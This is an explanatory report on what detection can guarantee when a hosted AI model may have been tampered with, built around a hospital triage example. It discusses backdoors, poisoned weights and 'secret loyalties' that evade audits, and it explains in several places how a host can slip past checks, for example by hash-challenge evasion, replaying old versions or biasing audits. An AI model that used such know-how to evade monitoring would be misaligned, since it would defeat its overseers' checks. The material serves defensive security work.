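# What detection can assure when a deployed AI system may have been tampered with

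## What can be changed in a deployed AI system, and by whom

A deployed AI system is a trained model plus the machines and software that let it answer requests. Most people who rely on large language models send text over a network to a company that runs the model and returns an answer. Anyone who can reach the model, the software around it, or the answer in transit can change what the user receives, and the user usually sees only the text on the screen.

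A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine what it computes. The operator is the organisation that configures the service, and the system prompt is the standing instructions that the operator puts before every user request. The serving stack is all the hardware and software, apart from the weights, that turns a request into an answer. The host is the party that runs this hardware, or an attacker who has taken that party's place. The verifier is the person or program that checks whether the system is the one promised.

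Security specialists call freedom from tampering integrity, and group it with confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and availability (the service stays up). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the term to AI systems that are free from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise their outputs or behaviour. Because this definition depends on permission, a host that quietly swaps in a cheaper model violates integrity whatever its motive, while retraining a model with the customer's consent does not.

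Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests. Subversion can be a steady political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions, or a backdoor that stays dormant until a trigger phrase appears. At the far end are what they call sophisticated secret loyalties, where the model schemes on the attacker's behalf without any trigger. They judge that current models lack the awareness and agency for such scheming. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML conference, reports that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models, and that these get past audits that look only at inputs and outputs. The two claims are compatible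 because the position paper counts any undisclosed service to somebody's interests as a loyalty, even without scheming.

Banerjee and Aarne focus mostly on poisoned training data. They rank direct changes to finished weights lower because crude ones, such as setting weights to zero or adding noise, stand out against the developer's saved checkpoints and loss records. A customer of an outside host does not have those records. Banerjee and Aarne do worry about one change after training, the model swap, in which an attacker replaces the approved weights with a poisoned set prepared elsewhere.

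Suppose a hospital group sends 100,000 requests a day to a triage model, which sorts patients by urgency. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it, and an outside company hosts it. An attacker alters 1 answer in 10,000, or 10 a day. One altered answer might tell a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday, when the original would have sent them to emergency care. Even if all 10 answers were right before and wrong afterwards, the model's accuracy falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point, which no performance dashboard will show.

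### The path of one request

A nurse enters a patient's symptoms, and the hospital's software sends them to an AI model over an encrypted connection. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading or changing the text only until it reaches the other end of that connection, which may not be the model's host. Many customers reach models through a router, a company that accepts requests for several providers at one address and forwards each request under its own account. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a separate one to the provider. The router could therefore change the symptoms before the model receives them.

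Software then joins the request to the system prompt and any other material the model should read, such as the hospital's triage guidelines. Somebody who can edit the prompt needs no skill in machine learning, since one added sentence may be enough to make the model play down a particular complaint. A subtler attack, which Banerjee and Aarne mention in a footnote, is to add the password for a backdoor already in the weights. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, explains that such edits meet little resistance because the system prompt, user text and retrieved documents all reach the model as tokens (fragments of words) in a single sequence. Nothing in current models enforces a boundary between them.

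The rest of the serving stack can also be changed. One program groups requests from different customers, caches intermediate results and picks each token of the answer from the probabilities that the model computes. New code here can change answers without changing the weight file. In a February 2026 post on backdoors in open-weight models, Microsoft treats this as the familiar half of the problem, because scanners already exist for malicious code, whereas a behaviour hidden in the weights involves no such code. Firmware, the built-in programs that start and run each hardware component, sits below the software. According to Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one machine may hold tens or hundreds of small controllers with programmable firmware, and a compromised network card could act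 as a man in the middle inside the server.

An attacker could change the weights on disk or in memory. An open-weight file has usually passed from its developer to a public repository, perhaps to a mirror, and then to the host. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a malicious maintainer, someone using a hijacked publishing account, and someone intercepting the file between mirror and user as attackers who could substitute it. Such an attacker cannot see the victim's queries or the model's answers afterwards, and so must decide in advance which kinds of input will trigger the change. In the hospital's case, that means guessing at wording that appears in about one in 10,000 requests, whereas an attacker inside the host could pick patients by name.

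When the service starts, it copies the weights from disk into memory. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) considers attackers, including another customer on the same cloud hardware, who change individual bits in this copy while the model runs. The attack does not change the file on disk.

Finally, the answer can be changed after the model produces it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) includes such rewriting in its attack model, and gives flipped negations and swapped names as examples. Adding one word turns "urgent" into "not urgent". *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) shows that a relay can make the same change without the host's involvement. Defences against malicious instructions do not help here, because they rely on the text having come from the model. As a remedy, the paper proposes that the provider sign each response.

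Any of these routes could cause the hospital's 10 wrong answers a day. But they leave traces in different places, so a check on the weight file would find only a substitution on disk.

Zhou and colleagues put the hospital's side of the bargain into a formula. Let *M\** be the model that the customer contracted for and *S* the function that actually serves requests. For every request *x* in the workload, what they call service integrity requires

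D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

where S(x) and M\*(x) are probability distributions over complete answers, D is a measure of distance that the contract names, and ε is an allowance for harmless numerical differences between machines. (A companion condition covers honest billing.) A lot hangs on ε. Take D to be total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. An attacker who alters particular requests every time they occur can push the distance close to 1 on those requests, a flagrant breach, but on inputs that a verifier may never try. An attacker who instead picks answers at random, each with probability 1 in 10,000, moves every distribution by at most 0.0001. An ε wide enough for ordinary hardware differences may well cover that, and then the contract, read literally, has not been broken.

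### Hashes, signatures and evidence from hardware

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The hospital can download the open weights, compute their hash and compare it with the hash of the host's file. This check is useful only if the hospital's own hash is a trusted reference, meaning a copy, hash or record of the approved system that the attacker could not alter, and if the host's machine reports its file's hash correctly. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodic checks of this kind on served models, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They see no easy equivalent during training, because the weights change constantly and leave no stable reference.

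A digital signature is a code attached to a file or message that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. An attacker can still present an old, properly signed version with a known flaw, which is one form of replay, because the signature does not show whether the file is current. Regenscheid adds that anyone who steals the private key can sign anything, so every signing scheme needs a way to recover from a stolen key.

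A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to protect code and data from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. Zhou and colleagues report that on Nvidia's Hopper processors, this protection slows most language-model queries by less than 7%, so speed is no longer much of an objection to using it. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement of what software it has loaded, which a remote verifier can compare with a trusted reference.

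Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer cannot enable a TEE or check its attestation unless the provider makes this possible. Of the 50 defences they evaluated, customers and application developers could deploy 20 on their own, none of them hardware or cryptographic. The hospital would therefore have to get a requirement for such evidence into its contract before it has any reason to suspect tampering.

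### Preventing a change, noticing it, undoing it

NIST's firmware guidelines, SP 800-193 (final version, Regenscheid 2018), separate three tasks that discussions of AI security often treat as one. Protection keeps code and critical data from unauthorised change, detection discovers that a change has happened, and recovery restores a sound state. According to the draft version, detection and recovery are included because protection may be imperfect, or impractical on some kinds of device.

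The same hash can be used for protection or detection. A server that refuses to load weights with the wrong hash fails closed, meaning it withholds service until the check succeeds. If it instead loads the weights and logs the hash, it does not prevent their use, and the log helps only if somebody reads it and the attacker cannot edit it.

Much of the advice on weights is preventive. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, for instance, recommends encryption, secure servers and role-based access. The threats it lists beside those controls are mostly theft and extraction, and protection against theft only partly protects against tampering. Encryption on disk makes it harder for an outsider to swap the file, but it does little against an administrator whose machines have to decrypt the weights to use them.

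Every check starts from some component that the verifier has to trust because, in the words of Regenscheid's draft, "its misbehavior cannot be detected". Engineers call this component a root of trust. If a program on the host's machine computes the hash for the hospital, the root of trust is that program, which belongs to the host, the party being checked.

The hospital can always download the open weights again, but according to the draft, the restored version may be the same one the attacker broke into, so the cycle of attack and recovery could repeat. Restoring clean weights also doesn't retract the altered answers already given. If the tampering goes unnoticed for 30 days, 300 of the 3 million answers from that period will have been altered, and the hospital can look for them only if it kept its own record of the requests and answers.

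### Five positions an attacker can hold

Whether a check is any use depends on whether the attacker can write to the check as well as to the system.

| Position | Can write to | Checks within reach | Checks normally out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can write to stored files | Weight and configuration files before the service loads them | A hash stored beside the file | A hash or signing key kept elsewhere; tests of the running model |
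| Another customer on the same machine | Some bits of shared memory, including weights or caches after loading | None directly, though a hash of the file on disk passes anyway | Checks on memory or on answers |
| An insider at the operator | System prompt, configuration, choice of model version | Approval records, internal logs, often the reference hash itself | Records that another department or an outside party holds |
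| The host's administrator | Software, prompts, weights on disk and in memory, answers | Every check that runs as ordinary software on the machine, and its logs | A working TEE and its attestation; the hospital's own records and copy of the weights |
| Someone with physical possession of the hardware | All of that, plus firmware, chips and the wiring between them | Possibly the hardware evidence too | Records and computations on other premises |

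In the example, the operator is the hospital group, whose software team writes the system prompt and keeps the reference hash. At a large AI company, the operator and host are often the same firm. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) describes insiders at a cloud provider or developer who could change configuration files, parameters or the whole model. It lists missing logs as a separate threat, because such changes go undiscovered without logs. Banerjee and Aarne propose requiring several people to approve each deployment and someone independent to confirm that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint. They concede that these safeguards are weakest against executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

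The positions are defined by what someone can access, not by job title. An intruder who steals an administrator's password holds the administrator's position until somebody locks him out. The staff of a router hold a narrower version of it. They cannot access the weights, but they handle prompts and answers and could alter them. Even a perfect attestation from the host's processors would not show what happened to an answer after it left the host.

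Physical possession of a machine differs from administrative access because some safeguards accept physical presence as authorization. Regenscheid's draft describes firmware that accepts an update when a person at the machine presses a button or sets a jumper. This keeps out remote attackers, but not rogue administrators or anyone else with physical access. The draft leaves protection against them to locks, guards and other measures outside its scope. The hospital has no say over those measures. Its host owns the machines and controls access to the room, so the host can act both as administrator and as the person physically present.

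## Theory: why whoever controls the machines can be caught but not always stopped

A host that controls every machine between the hospital's request and the answer can return any text it likes. The case for relying on detection against such a host runs in four steps:

1. The answer depends on weights, prompts and software that the host can overwrite.
2. If the hospital's check runs on the host's machine, the host can alter the check as well.
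3. If the check runs elsewhere, the verifier has only what the host sends to go on.
4. So a check can expose a change, or give the hospital grounds to refuse an answer, but it cannot make the host produce the right one.

No protocol can guarantee the hospital the right answer whatever the host does, unless the hospital can already run the model itself. Such a protocol would have to work even if the host sent nothing, and a hospital that can get the right answer without the host already has the means to run the model. Signatures and encryption don't change this, since neither can supply an answer that the host never sent.

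The proof applies only when the hospital depends entirely on machines the attacker controls. Often it doesn't, so some prevention is still possible.

### Keeping something out of the host's reach

The simplest way to keep an outside host away from the triage model is for the hospital group to download the open weights and run the model on its own servers. However, the hospital's own staff could still alter the weights, and somebody may have altered the file before the hospital downloaded it.

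A hospital that needs other people's machines can ask for isolated memory. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that unpacks software and model files only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). If the TEE works, the administrator can no longer write to the state that the answer depends on. However, according to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, such a design does not cover physical attacks or side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that current TEEs were not designed to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computation inside and accept only a few kinds of request. The device is still only a proposal, so a host with physical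 possession of the machines remains a problem.

Error correction can help against an attacker who can change only a few bits. Suppose a machine stores each bit three times and reads it by majority. If one copy flips, the majority is still right. If two flip, the majority is wrong, but the copies disagree, so the reader can tell that something changed. If all three flip, there is no sign of a change. More generally, if any two valid patterns in a code differ in at least *d* positions (d = 3 for three copies), a reader can correct up to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ changes, or detect up to d − 1 if it only looks for errors. Detection can handle more changes than correction, but both fail against an attacker who can write to every position, because that attacker can write a different valid pattern.

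*RADAR* (2021) applies the idea to a model's weights. It stores a small checksum for each group of weights in memory on the processor chip, and assumes that an attacker can flip bits in main memory but cannot touch the on-chip memory. The processor recomputes the checksum whenever it loads a group. A plain checksum catches any odd number of flips in the most significant bits of a group's weights, so an attacker could try to evade it by flipping those bits in pairs. *RADAR* makes this harder by masking the weights and mixing up the groups. The scheme is suited to defending against the customer on the same machine from the earlier table, but not against an administrator, who could run software without the checksums.

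Replicas work like copies of a bit. Suppose the hospital sends each request to three hosts running the same model and compares the urgency categories they return, since the wording might differ between machines even without tampering. What an attacker can achieve depends on how many hosts he controls and on the hospital's rule for accepting an answer.

| Hosts under the attacker's control | Hospital follows the majority | Hospital acts only if all three agree | Each answer comes with a proof that the hospital can check |
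|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| 1 | Right answer | Right answer or none | Right answer |
| 2 | Possibly a wrong answer, with one host dissenting | Right answer or none | Right answer |
| 3 | Possibly a wrong answer, with no dissent | Possibly a wrong answer, with no dissent | Right answer or none |

Suppose each of the three hosts has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control, independently of the others. The chance that attackers control a majority is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If the hospital requires all three hosts to agree, attackers must control all of them to get a wrong answer accepted, and the chance of that is 1 in 8,000. But an attacker who controls any one host can then block the service, and the chance that at least one host is under attack is about 14%. These figures assume the hosts are independent, which may not be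 true if three companies rent machines from the same cloud provider, since one administrator there may be able to control all three.

With checkable proofs, one honest host is enough, because the hospital can reject false answers instead of having to outvote them, though producing such proofs for a large model may be too expensive. Beaver's thesis, *Security, Fault-Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems*, contains a similar result. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, a faulty majority of processors can stop the computation by withdrawing but cannot make the honest minority adopt wrong values.

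The hospital has an easier job than most replicated systems because it counts the votes itself. Suppose instead that three machines have to reach agreement by sending messages to one another, with no trusted vote counter. One malicious machine can then send conflicting messages to the other two. No deterministic protocol solves this problem, known as the Byzantine generals problem, if a third or more of the machines may be faulty. Graham's *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements* shows that random choices can help, but only to a limited extent. With three processors, one of them controlled by the strongest possible adversary, the best achievable chance of agreement is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%. This is why lecture notes from MIT give 3f + 1 as the number of replicas needed to cope with *f* malicious ones, or four machines if one is malicious.

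Three machines are enough to get a correct result when one is malicious, if they share a broadcast channel, on which everyone is sure to receive the same message. Beaver proves in *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* that *n* processors with such a channel can compute any function correctly as long as fewer than half are malicious. So an honest majority can prevent a wrong result, but only if someone has arranged for a trustworthy count or channel.

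### Checks that run on the host's machine

A hospital with only one host might ask it for a hash of the weights. The host could reply with a hash it saved earlier, so the hospital can pick a fresh random number and ask for a hash of that number and the weights together. The host cannot compute this hash without the approved weights, but it can keep them on one disk for answering such requests and serve patients from an altered copy on another. A correct reply therefore shows that the host has the approved weights, but doesn't show whether it uses them to serve patients.

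In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) gave a famous reason to doubt that inspecting the host's software would help. He altered a C compiler, the program that translates C source code into an executable that a machine can run. Whenever the altered compiler translated the Unix login command, it added a password that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's own source code would soon have noticed this, so he added a second piece of hidden code that inserted both pieces into the new compiler whenever the compiler translated itself. Thompson could then delete both from the source, and each new compiler built from the clean source would still contain them, as long as it was built with the altered one.

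If an attacker had tampered with its compiler, the hospital's host could publish every line of its serving software and still run something else without knowing it. Thompson pointed out that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, including a loader or a processor's microcode, and that such changes get harder to find the lower the level of the program.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave a reply. Take the simple case of a suspect compiler A whose supplier claims to have built it from source code *s* using a compiler built from that same source. The tester finds an unrelated compiler T, uses it to compile *s*, and then compiles *s* again with the result. If compile(s, C) stands for what compiler C makes of source code *s*, the test is whether

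compile(s, compile(s, T)) = A

holds bit for bit. The inner result will usually differ from A as a file, because different compilers translate the same source in different ways. But if A really corresponds to *s*, the two files are the same program and should behave alike, so each should turn *s* into the same output. (The program must be deterministic for this to work.) Hidden code in A that is absent from *s* would not appear in the result unless T or the tester's machine inserted it too, so the comparison would fail.

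Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC, a small Lisp compiler and a deliberately corrupted version of that Lisp compiler. The two Lisp compilers produced identical code for a program that calculates factorials, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the corruption. They produced different code for a toy login program. Double-compiling exposed the corrupted version without the tester having to guess that a login program was the trigger.

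An attacker could defeat the test by planting the same hidden code in the trusted compiler, T. But the attacker would have to do this in advance, without knowing which compiler the tester will choose, and the tester can repeat the test with several. Wheeler therefore compares a pass to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, unless somebody has proved that T is correct. He also notes that the method shows only that the executable matches the source, so somebody still has to read the source for malicious code.

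This answers Thompson well, but it is of limited help to the hospital. Weights do not come from source code by a repeatable translation, so to run an equivalent test the hospital would need the training data and a training process that produces the same numbers every time. Even for ordinary software, Wheeler describes a way around his test, in which the inspector receives a clean file while the machine runs a different one. He suggests shutting the machine down and reading its storage directly, or extending the test to more of the surrounding software to leave fewer places to make the switch. The hospital would need the host's help to do either on the host's premises.

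Whether a host can alter a check on its own machine depends on which components it controls. In attestation, one component often measures another and passes the evidence to a third. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) shows how to identify every component that could alter a piece of evidence if an adversary corrupted it, and how to find the smallest sets of tampering opportunities that would let the adversary avoid detection. It also shows how to add signatures so that fewer components can tamper with the evidence. But an administrator can corrupt all the ordinary software, which leaves only the trusted execution environment's (TEE's) own measurements to rely on.

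### Checks that run somewhere else

A verifier on another machine can check only the records it receives. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a system that examines logged answers for signs that someone is using them to smuggle out model weights. Its stated assumptions include complete and correct logging. An attacker who can send answers without logging them, or log what the model would have said and send something else, evades the check even if the verifier is trustworthy.

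The paper suggests keeping the records in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which one short value commits the record-keeper to every entry. If somebody edits an entry later, the value no longer matches the records. This method can't detect an entry that was false when the host wrote it.

The hospital is in a better position than that verifier because it receives the answers and keeps its own copy of each request and answer, which the host cannot edit. If the model is open-weight, the hospital can later run a saved request on its own machine and compare the answers. A remote verifier that receives the answers therefore has more than the host's word, since the answers themselves are evidence and the host has to deliver them to do any harm.

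The difficulty is deciding when to compare the answers. If the hospital recomputes every answer before acting on it, it is running the model itself and doesn't need the host. If it recomputes a sample at the end of the week, it does far less computation, but by then the patient with chest pain has already gone home. The chance that the sample includes an altered answer depends on its size and on how many answers were altered. If only 10 in 100,000 were altered, a small sample will probably miss them all.

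### Failing closed, and what there is to withhold

A check can stop the host as well as detect tampering if the host needs something the verifier can withhold. The usual example is a decryption key. In NVIDIA's design, the model's developer supplies encrypted weights and leaves the key with a separate key-release service. The host starts the approved software in a TEE, and the service sends the key into the TEE only if the attestation of the processors, firmware and software matches its trusted reference. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the system to "fail closed" when the evidence or the reference values do not match.

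The host can still alter the software, but then it cannot read the weights. The check itself only detects the change. The host cannot run that model on the altered system because the verifier still holds the key.

This works only until the service releases the key. Detecting a later change to the running system requires another check, and an attacker may be able to tamper with the system after that check but before the system is used. NVIDIA also lists risks that a successful check does not cover, including flaws in the approved software and a corrupt administrator at the key-release service, who could approve the wrong thing.

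Encrypting a copy of the hospital's triage model would not stop a host from running an altered version, because the model's weights are public. A host that fails the check, or never asks for a key, can download them, alter them and start answering the hospital's requests.

The host does not have the patients' symptoms, so the hospital can fail closed even though the weights are public. It can encrypt each request so that only a TEE that has passed attestation can read it, and reject any reply that lacks the TEE's signature. An altered copy running elsewhere on the host's machines could not read the requests, and the hospital would discard its replies. This protection again depends entirely on the TEE.

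A system that stops whenever a check fails also stops when the check is mistaken, and an attacker can shut down triage at night by making the check fail. A hospital that uses such a system therefore needs nurses who can sort patients without the model.

### What the host can do without breaking any cryptography

Even if all the encryption and signatures work, the host can still withhold or delay service. NVIDIA says that the operator can cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the machine. If the requests are encrypted, the host cannot single out patients by their symptoms, but it may be able to select requests by sender or time of day. A slow answer about chest pain can be as bad as a wrong one, and the delay looks like an ordinary network fault. The hospital's best protection is a deadline after which a nurse takes over.

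A party can also influence a result by stopping early. Suppose the hospital and the host agree to toss a coin over the network to decide whether the hospital will audit a batch of answers. The host chooses a bit and sends it in sealed form (cryptographers call this a commitment), the hospital replies with its own bit, and the host then opens the seal. If the bits differ, there is an audit. The host learns the outcome first, so if the outcome is an audit, it can claim a lost connection and never open the seal. If the hospital then tosses its own coin instead, the chance of an audit falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

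Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no protocol between two parties can remove this kind of advantage entirely. Suppose a protocol takes *r* rounds of messages, and two honest parties would end up with the same bit with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Then at least one of the parties has a way of cheating that pushes the other's result at least

ε / (4r + 1)

away from even odds. If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2, so a protocol of 100 rounds still leaves a bias of at least 0.12 percentage points. Adding rounds shrinks this minimum but never brings it to zero.

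Cleve's proof uses 4r + 1 simple cheaters, none of whom needs to break any cryptography. One quits at the start. Each of the others follows the protocol up to a certain round, checks the bit it would output if the other side stopped responding, and decides whether to quit now or one round later. The average bias these cheaters cause is at least as large as the formula. The result extends to larger groups when half or more of the members may be faulty. When fewer than half may be faulty, protocols with negligible bias exist, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

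Cleve's theorem rules out complete fairness, meaning a guarantee that a party gains nothing by stopping early. The hospital can still avoid a bias that is useful to the host in one of two ways. It can choose its audits without consulting the host, or it can count every broken-off toss as an audit. In the second case, the host can still bias the result by quitting, but only towards the audit it wants to avoid.

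The host can also replay old versions. If the hospital signs a new system prompt on Tuesday because Monday's version handled chest pain badly, the host can keep using Monday's. NVIDIA requires the hardware's evidence to include a nonce, a fresh random number from the verifier, which stops the host from sending last week's attestation. But the host can still run old software and send fresh evidence of it, and the verifier can detect this only if it knows that Tuesday's version exists.

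That is difficult if several people make changes and each learns of the others' changes from the host. The host can then equivocate, showing Tuesday's version to one person and Monday's to another. Mazières and Shasha (2002), in *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage*, studied how far users can protect themselves when they keep shared files on a server they do not trust. Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, built a working file system on this idea. One of their motives was a 2003 break-in at the Debian Linux project, after which administrators froze development for several days while they checked the damage by hand.

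The simplest version of their method keeps a list of every time anybody reads or writes a file. Each user signs each new entry together with the whole list before it. Before adding an entry, the user's software checks the signatures and checks that the user's own last entry is still there. Suppose Amira and Ben both maintain the hospital's triage prompt. Ben writes version 1 and Amira reads it. Amira then writes version 2, but the host hides this from Ben, who opens the file and finds version 1. They have now signed different histories:

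| User | History that the user has signed |
|---|---|
| Amira | Ben writes version 1; Amira reads version 1; Amira writes version 2 |
| Ben | Ben writes version 1; Amira reads version 1; Ben reads version 1 |

Neither list is a continuation of the other. If the host shows Ben a later change by Amira, her signature on it will cover a history that lacks Ben's last entry, and his software will detect the mismatch. The same happens to Amira if she sees Ben's next change. So after hiding a single edit, the host must permanently hide each person's later changes from the other to avoid detection. Li and colleagues call this property fork consistency. Amira and Ben can expose the fork by comparing their latest entries in one phone call.

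If they never talk, they may never find out. Amira might make her change and go on leave, and Ben, who doesn't know she was working, would have no reason to suspect anything. Li and colleagues say that fork consistency is the strongest integrity possible without a trusted party online, and they suggest several ways to add one. For example, a small trusted machine could sign an update to one file every 5 seconds. Users who see its updates know that the host can't have separated them for longer than that, and they will notice if the updates stop. Bilbro, in *Trust and Consistency in Distributed Systems*, describes a successor called SPORC that lets users move to a new server after a fork and recover a consistent version of their files.

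The method suits anything that people sign, such as prompts, lists of approved models and records of who changed what. The operator of a transparency log, which is a public append-only record, could likewise show different people different versions. Fork consistency does not extend to the model's answers. Nobody at the hospital has signed the right answer to a question it has just asked, so an answer can be altered while the files remain consistent.

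### Attackers who would rather not be caught

Even if the hospital can only detect cheating, not prevent it, the risk of being caught might keep the host honest. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010), a longer version of a 2007 paper, formally defines this kind of security. Cryptographers had mostly designed protocols either for parties who follow the rules but snoop, or for parties who will do anything. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell think this describes many companies and governments fairly well.

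Their definition includes a deterrence factor, *q*, between 0 and 1. If an adversary's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch the adversary with probability at least *qp*. This guarantee must hold for every strategy, but it does not rule out successful cheating.

One of their protocols shows how a designer can choose *q*. Two parties want to compute something from their private data. One of them prepares ℓ disguised copies of the computation, and the other picks all but one at random to open and inspect. If a single copy is crooked, it escapes only by being the one left closed, which has a chance of 1/ℓ. The protocol also splits each bit of private input into *m* random pieces, to block another kind of cheating, and the two measures together give

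q = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

When ℓ and *m* are both 3, *q* is 1/2, and when both are 10, it is about 0.9. A language-model host runs no such protocol, and the hospital's own checks have no single *q*. The same check might be almost certain to catch a host that swaps in a cheaper model for everybody but almost certain to miss one that alters 10 answers a day.

Whether a detection probability q deters an attacker depends on his gain from cheating, G, and his loss if caught, L. If a cheat who gets caught keeps the gain, he expects to lose by cheating when qL > G. If he has to give it back, he expects to lose when q(G + L) > G. Suppose the host would save $200,000 by secretly using a cheaper model and would lose $600,000 in contracts if the hospital found out. The hospital needs a detection probability above 1/3 if the host keeps the savings, and above 1/4 if the contract lets the hospital recover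 them. Aumann and Lindell make a similar distinction. In the strongest version of their definition, a cheat who is caught learns nothing, and they compare the weaker version to letting a bank robber keep the money.

The loss is also smaller if the hospital cannot prove what happened. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes this as a drawback of the original definition, under which an honest party may catch a cheat but be unable to prove it to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi changed the model in 2012 so that the honest party can produce a proof that any third party can check. For a hosted model, the provider's signature on each response would supply part of that proof, since the host could not later deny having sent the altered answer.

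The covert model fits a commercial host with a reputation and a long contract well. It does not fit an intruder who uses a stolen administrator's password and so risks somebody else's reputation, an employee who will be out of the country before anyone reads the logs, or a foreign intelligence service that has no contract to lose and expects to deny everything. For such attackers, L may be smaller than G. If it is, and they keep their gains when caught, even certain detection does not deter them, since *q* cannot exceed 1. For example, an attacker who wants a particular patient sent home has already succeeded by the time the hospital finds the altered answer.

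## Theory: how likely a check is to find a change

A hospital that checks only a sample of its host's answers will usually catch persistent cheating eventually, but the harm done before then depends mainly on the size of the sample. Suppose the hospital waits until each day's 100,000 answers have arrived, picks 1,000 of the requests at random, runs them on its own clean copy of the triage model and compares the urgency categories. The host alters 1 answer in 10,000, as before.

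### The sampling rule

Let ε be the fraction of answers that the host alters, here 0.0001. One random check misses the tampering with probability 1 − ε, so *m* checks all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−εm). To keep the chance of missing it at or below some limit η, it is therefore enough to make

m = ln(1/η) / ε

checks. If the hospital wants to be 95% sure of catching the host, η is 0.05, ln(1/η) is about 3, and the hospital needs about 30,000 checks. At 1,000 a day this takes 30 days, and by then the host has sent out about 300 altered answers.

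| Chance of having caught the host | Checks needed | Days at 1,000 checks a day | Altered answers sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,900 | 7 | 70 |
| 90% | 23,000 | 23 | 230 |
| 95% | 30,000 | 30 | 300 |
| 99% | 46,000 | 46 | 460 |

Altering answers less often delays detection, but on average it doesn't let the host send more altered answers before the hospital catches one. If the host alters one answer a day instead of 10, the hospital needs 300 days to be 95% sure of catching it, but the host still sends about 300 altered answers in that time. Because the hospital checks 1 request in 100, each altered answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being checked, however many others there are. On average, the first altered answer the hospital catches is the host's 100th.

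The algebra shows why rarity drops out. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that the first hit takes 1/ε random checks on average. If the hospital checks a fraction *s* of its requests, it handles 1/(εs) requests in that time, and the host alters a fraction ε of them:

ε × 1/(εs) = 1/s

To bring the average down from 100 to 10, the hospital would have to check 10,000 requests a day, which means doing a tenth of the host's computing itself.

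An attacker who wants to harm one particular patient needs to alter only one answer, and the sample has a 99% chance of missing it. The chance of missing all 10 of a day's altered answers is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Random sampling therefore limits how long a campaign lasts, but it gives the first patient almost no protection.

The hospital can improve on this by checking more often where a wrong answer would do the most harm. Suppose 2,000 of the day's requests mention chest pain, and the hospital uses half of its 1,000 checks on them. It then checks a quarter of the chest-pain requests, and an attacker who targets those patients gets about 4 altered answers on average before the first catch. That leaves 500 checks for the other 98,000 requests, so an attacker who targets those gets about 196.

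### What the rule assumes

The average of 1/s altered answers assumes that the hospital recognises every altered answer it checks. If it recognises each one only with probability *p*, the average rises to 1/(ps). For example, if it recognises half of them, the average is 200 instead of 100.

That case is optimistic because it assumes *p* is the same for every altered answer. An attacker who knows what the hospital compares will choose changes that the comparison can't detect. If the host removes a warning about a drug interaction but leaves the urgency category alone, no number of category comparisons will reveal the change. For a real test of a model's answers, *p* can only be measured by experiment. Even a protocol that proves what the host computed has some chance of accepting a false proof.

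The host must also be unable to tell which requests the hospital will check. If the hospital checks every 100th request, the host can use the approved model for those and tamper with the rest. If the hospital sends test questions from a separate account during office hours, the host can use the approved model for that account. The hospital can avoid both problems by choosing which answers to check after they have arrived, using random numbers from its own machine, because the host can no longer replace an altered answer. Test questions don't offer this protection, since the host sees each one before answering it.

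### Testers who ask their own questions

Much testing of AI models still uses prepared questions. A black-box audit examines only a model's inputs and outputs. Srivastava's paper, a single-author preprint from February 2026, derives limits on what such an audit can reveal about a model with a hidden trigger. The paper assumes that the model behaves exactly like a safe one unless the trigger is present, and that the trigger appears in at most a fraction ε of the tester's questions but in at least a fraction δ of live requests. One of its examples is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then used in a snowy region.

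The tester wants to estimate the average harm, or loss, that the model will cause in live use, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *L* be the difference in loss between a triggered request and an ordinary one. A passive tester draws *m* questions at random from a fixed collection. Whatever method this tester uses to turn the answers into an estimate, the expected error for at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe, is no less than

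(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

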